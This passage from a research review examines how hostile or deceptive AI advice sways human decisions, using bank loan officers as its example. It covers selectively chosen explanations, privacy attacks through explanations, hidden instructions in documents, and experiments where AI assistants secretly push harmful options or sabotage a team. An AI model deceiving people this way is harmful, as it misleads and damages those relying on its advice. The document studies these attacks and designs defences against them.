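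The bank could avoid breaking its policy by choosing the policy afterwards. In another example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. The model would accept a man who earned €28,000, or a woman of 31 who earned €26,000 and had a permanent job. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so the standard rule of preferring fewer changes would select the first and reveal the role of sex. Another standard rule prefers the smallest total change. The distances are 1.044 and 1.025, so this rule would narrowly favour the second explanation.

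Hinns and colleagues found that auditors often could not detect such selection even with full access to the procedure, because legitimate explanations already vary so much. They recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible. The bank could then no longer choose a convenient rule for each applicant, but it could still choose a single rule for all applicants that tends to keep sex out of the explanations.

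### Private information in explanations

An honest explanation can also give away information. If a bank tells a customer how much his income added to his score, someone else who obtains that figure may be able to work out his income. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, find out whose records it was trained on, or reconstruct someone's data.

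Explanations can make a model much easier to copy. In an early study, Milli and colleagues used explanations that gave a model's sensitivity to each pixel to train a copy that recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy after 10 queries. They needed 1,000 queries when they used only the model's answers. Counterfactual explanations also help, because they show where a small change would reverse a decision. In one study, a copy made using them agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries.

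Shokri and colleagues were the first to show that explanations can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. If a bank trained the model only on customers who had fallen behind on their payments, for example, this would reveal that the person was one of them. The risk varies a great deal between datasets. In one test on credit data, an attack identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. If half of the records it checked came from the training data, about 84% of those it flagged would be training records. On several other datasets, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing.

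Explanations can also expose private data about people whose records were not used to train the model. Using commercial AI services, Luo and colleagues reconstructed customers' private data from their explanation reports. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model was not given that information, because other features were related to it.

Oksuz and colleagues warn that such results can overstate how much the explanations help the attacker, since a new attack may also use a better procedure. The right comparison is with the same attacker without the explanation. They also found no type of explanation that is always unsafe, and few mature studies of text explanations.

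Each defence covers only part of the problem. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model reveals about any one training record, does not protect a new applicant's explanation report. Another defence alters the model's confidence scores, but attacks that used explanations still worked well against it. Altering the explanations can help more. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defences reduced leaks about training records by 46.5 to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Withholding explanations is not enough, because an attacker can sometimes derive similar information from the model's answers. For explanation reports, ordinary precautions such as encryption, restricted access and early deletion matter most.

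### Protecting the decision

A bank can record where each piece of information came from and who has changed it, so that staff can trace a strange recommendation to its source. The record should also cover anything the AI has stored, because the finance chief in Microsoft's example would have found nothing wrong in that day's documents. But a document can be authentic and still dishonest. The Connecticut filing did come from the plaintiff, and the prompts Microsoft found came from real companies. Microsoft's assistants also separate the user's instructions from outside content, which helps against hidden commands but not against false statements.

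Checks work better if they don't depend on the model or the material that an attacker may have corrupted. In Rawal and colleagues' experiment, AXE used only real cases, but the two older checks altered cases artificially, much as LIME and SHAP do. A model built to deceive the explanations could therefore also deceive those two checks.

A second language model is only partly independent of the first, because it may follow the same hidden instruction. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of tampered documents. Only 1% will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but the second model adds nothing if it misses the same documents as the first. Asking an employer to confirm an applicant's income is a more independent check than having another model read the same payslip.

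The officer judges more independently if she records her own answer before she sees the advice. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people who answered first were less likely to accept wrong verdicts, although nobody had planted those errors. To limit the extra time and the risk that officers reject good advice, a bank could ask for a first answer on only a random sample of applications. But a first answer gives little protection if the attacker has altered the application itself.

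The bank can also monitor how often officers agree with the AI, but the overall rate is a poor way to detect an attack. Suppose officers normally agree on 80% of 1,000 applications a month, and an attacker reverses the advice on 20 of them. Agreement falls to 78.4% if the officers reject all 20 altered recommendations and rises to 80.4% if they accept them all. Chance alone can easily move the monthly rate by 2 points, so the bank would probably notice neither change.

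The bank would do better to compare the AI's advice with the officers' first answers separately for each type of loan. Suppose the 20 applications were among 40 for the same type of loan. The officers' first answers would normally match the AI's advice on 16 of those 20, but now match it on only four. Agreement for that type of loan falls from 80% to 50%, far more than chance would explain. The bank would still have to find out whether the cause was an attack, a software update or a change in who was applying. If the attacker has altered the documents so that the officers and the AI make the same mistakes, agreement will stay high, and the bank will need outside evidence, such as the employer's confirmation, to discover the problem.

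## Experiments on hostile advice and misleading explanations

Researchers who study what a hostile adviser can do have to play the attacker themselves, usually with volunteers who answer exam questions or make hypothetical choices. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested an attacker who cannot change the AI's answer but controls the explanation beside it. When the AI is wrong, the attacker tries to make the explanation convincing enough that people trust the answer anyway.

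The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation from a language model. The AI was right on 10 questions and wrong on 30. For example, one question asked what keeps food out of the larynx when a person swallows, and the AI wrongly answered that the epiglottis moves upward. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for each rating. The bottom row of the table combines the published averages.

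| What people said they judged by | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Their attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 |

People gave the explanation as the reason for their judgment about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues measure this with the trust miscalibration gap, which is average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations minus average trust in right answers with ordinary ones. A gap near zero means people's trust hardly depends on whether the AI is right. The gap was -0.06 when people judged by the explanation, -1.29 when they judged by their own knowledge, and about -0.38 overall.

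It also varied with the difficulty and subject of the question.

| Questions | Trust when wrong | Trust when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | -1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | -0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | 0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | -1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | -1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | -1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | -0.08 |
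| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | 0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | 0.51 |

On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people are easier to mislead in subjects that depend on facts, where an explanation can sound authoritative, than in subjects that depend on reasoning. But history also depends on facts, and people distinguished right from wrong answers best in history and politics. Difficulty may explain part of the difference between subjects. The researchers analysed difficulty and subject separately, so people would also seem easier to mislead in a subject that had harder questions.

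Participants without a degree had smaller gaps (-0.19 to -0.26) than those with a bachelor's or master's degree (-0.56 and -0.59). People aged 18 to 24 had a gap of only -0.14, while every older group had a gap of about -0.5 or wider. These two results probably overlap, since many of the youngest participants may have been students who had not finished a degree. Fan and colleagues also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but the participants who strongly trusted AI, only about five people, had the largest gap of any trust group (-1.17).

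### What the trust ratings leave out

Participants in this experiment made no decisions and gave no answers of their own, so it is impossible to calculate RAIR or RSR or to tell whether anyone abandoned a right answer. The survey also measured trust in the explanation rather than acceptance of the answer. A person may find an explanation clear, rate it 5, and still choose another option.

The most striking figures, 4.53 and 4.59, come only from ratings that people said they based on the explanation. Sorting ratings by people's stated reasons can hide cases where they noticed a mistake. Suppose a nurse knows that the epiglottis folds down during swallowing. She gives the wrong answer a 1 and says that she judged by her own knowledge, so her rating doesn't count towards the 4.53. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who didn't know the answer, so their failure to tell right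 from wrong is less surprising.

The list of reasons was also ambiguous. The option that Fan and colleagues interpret as prior knowledge read "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation". The nurse has no confidence in the AI's answer, so she might instead say that the explanation was unconvincing, which would put her in the other group. This may be why people who supposedly judged by their own knowledge still gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.47. Compared with other people, they trusted right answers much more and wrong answers about the same.

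A more basic problem is that the gap does not measure the effect of the attack, because it compares wrong answers with right ones. The attacker in this scenario takes an answer that is already wrong and makes its explanation more persuasive. To measure the effect of that change, researchers would need to compare wrong answers that have persuasive explanations with the same wrong answers that have ordinary ones. Suppose people rate their trust in right answers at 4.6 and in wrong answers with persuasive explanations at 4.5. The gap is then -0.1, however much they would have trusted the wrong answers with ordinary explanations. If that trust would have been 3.0, the attack raised it by 1.5 points, but if it would have been 4.5 anyway, the attack had no effect.

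It is also unclear how the explanations for right answers differed from those for wrong answers. Fan and colleagues' formula defines the former as having no persuasive framing, but they describe both kinds as using the same template in the experiment. The gap shows only how people respond to wrong answers if the template was the same, but it also includes the effect of the wording if the template differed. In some subjects, people trusted some styles more than the plainest versions, which suggests that wording matters, but the main result doesn't isolate its effect.

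The evidence on whether people learn to resist is also weak. Trust fell by an average of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. Fan and colleagues also report that trust falls after people detect several attacks in a row, but they counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. Someone who distrusts everything will give one low rating after another, whether or not she has detected anything.

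### Separating the explanation from the wrong answer

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true 20 statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation, a comparison missing from the experiment above.

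A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanations added considerably to the harm, but about 70% of the total shift came from the label, so an attacker who can change the label may not need a clever explanation.

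Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is harder to interpret, because people who already doubt a false headline can change their ratings only a little when the AI agrees with them. They can change their ratings more when the AI gives a wrong verdict, even if its explanation is no more persuasive.

Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic resisted wrong labels no better than others, and they believed false headlines slightly more when the AI explained its wrong verdict. The experiment did not test what participants actually knew, so real knowledge may still help. People believed false headlines less when the explanation, even if true, would not have shown that the headline was true, so some of them must have noticed the flaw.

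### From beliefs to choices

AI assistants with hidden aims can also change what people choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same using psychological tactics.

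In the personal problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with either hostile assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant in the purchases, 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but both are far below 60%. The third assistant's added tactics had little effect on these shifts. They may have made people more suspicious about purchases, since 28.9% of those who used the third assistant mentioned signs of hidden influence without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the second.

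Most people still rated the hostile assistants as helpful (76 to 87%, depending on the assistant and the type of problem). A bank that asked its loan officers whether they were satisfied with the AI would therefore be unlikely to discover an attack. But the choices were imaginary, and people might examine advice more carefully before spending their own money.

People can learn to ignore a bad adviser if they find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. Some participants had a model that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after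 each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better.

Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The questions were hard: students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing between the two options. Participants who never learned the answers therefore had little evidence that their adviser was bad. A loan officer has a similar problem with the applicants she turns down, because she never learns whether they would have repaid.

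### Attacks that make people distrust good advice

An attacker may instead want people to stop listening to a good system. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the timing of an AI's failures affects how much people rely on it afterwards. In the experiment, 225 people identified birds in photographs, first alone and then after seeing the answer of an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers made the AI fail on five of the first 16 photographs. For some participants these five were random, and for others they were photographs that most people felt sure about. The AI was then right on all ten remaining photographs.

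On those ten, people who had seen the AI fail on photographs they felt sure about agreed with it significantly less often (p = .031). They also reported less trust, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .07). How far the AI's wrong answers were from the right ones made no clear difference. The effect of timing makes sense, because people who already know the answer can recognize the failure without the kind of feedback given in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

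The effect was small, however, and the measure is imperfect because it counts every final answer that matched the AI's, including those people gave before they saw its advice. When people first disagreed with the AI, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched. Part of the difference may therefore come from their first answers, which the AI's earlier failures should hardly have affected.

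If the effect is real, repairing a system after an attack does not immediately restore people's reliance on it. In the second part of the experiment, the AI was always right, so every rejection of its advice was underreliance. If someone made a bank's AI give absurd advice on a few obvious loan applications, officers might keep ignoring its correct warnings about fraud after the bank had fixed the problem. But Lu and colleagues had no group whose AI never failed, so they could not measure how much the failures had reduced reliance. They also didn't report whether reliance recovered over the ten photographs, and ten would be too few to show how long recovery takes.

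Telling officers what went wrong and which recommendations were affected might help, though none of these experiments tested this. Lee and See found that people will keep using automation with a known fault, so a failure may do less lasting damage if it is explained than if it is left unexplained.

### What a deliberate opponent adds

People are vulnerable to deliberate and accidental errors for many of the same reasons. They accept wrong advice when a question is hard, when they know little about it, and when they cannot check the answer. The film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues had all three conditions but no attacker, and people followed a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. Experience helped radiologists reject wrong suggestions about mammograms, although even the most experienced accepted many of them.

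The experimental materials are often much the same, too. To study ordinary mistakes, Kim and colleagues asked a language model to justify wrong answers. Danry and colleagues did the same to study deception. A participant who sees only the answer and its explanation cannot know whether anyone meant to mislead her, so for a single piece of advice, the attacker's intention matters only if it changes what she sees.

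Hostile advice matters more over many decisions, because an attacker can choose where the errors fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's AI gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 applications. Officers catch 60% of the errors on easy applications and 20% of those on hard ones. If the errors are accidental and split evenly between the two kinds, the officers catch 20 and miss 30. If an attacker puts all 50 on hard applications, they catch 10 and miss 40. The AI is 95% accurate in both cases, so the bank can't tell from overall accuracy that it is worse off.

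An attacker can also bias the errors in one direction. Accidental mistakes may lead a bank to approve some bad loans and refuse some good ones, but an attacker might make every mistake favour one borrower or harm one group. Li and Yin (2024) found in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that altered explanations made people's decisions less fair in several tasks, although people rated these explanations much like ordinary ones.

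An attacker can exploit an adviser's good reputation. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had four conversations with a helpful model, learned each time that it had been right, and then discussed a question on which they had little confidence. For 24 of them, the model argued for the wrong answer in this last conversation, and it persuaded them significantly more often than chance. Following an adviser with a perfect record is usually sensible, so the feedback that protects people from an adviser that is always wrong can leave them vulnerable to one that is wrong only when it matters.

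An attacker can also adjust to the people it is trying to mislead. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant secretly worked against teams of three people in a trivia game. It lowered their scores, and the teams learned to distrust it only after it had done much of the harm.

Each false recommendation risks exposing the attacker, so deliberate errors may be fewer than accidental ones, though each is more dangerous. An accident such as a broken database query isn't limited by this risk, so it can corrupt scores for months and may do more total damage than a cautious attacker.

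None of these experiments measured that difference directly. In a suitable test, one group would see an AI's natural mistakes with the explanations it normally gives for them. A second group would see the same mistakes with explanations designed to mislead, and a third would see an equal number of mistakes that an attacker had placed on the hardest cases. Everyone would answer before and after seeing the advice. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the misleading explanations, and comparing the first and third would show what the attacker gains by choosing the cases.
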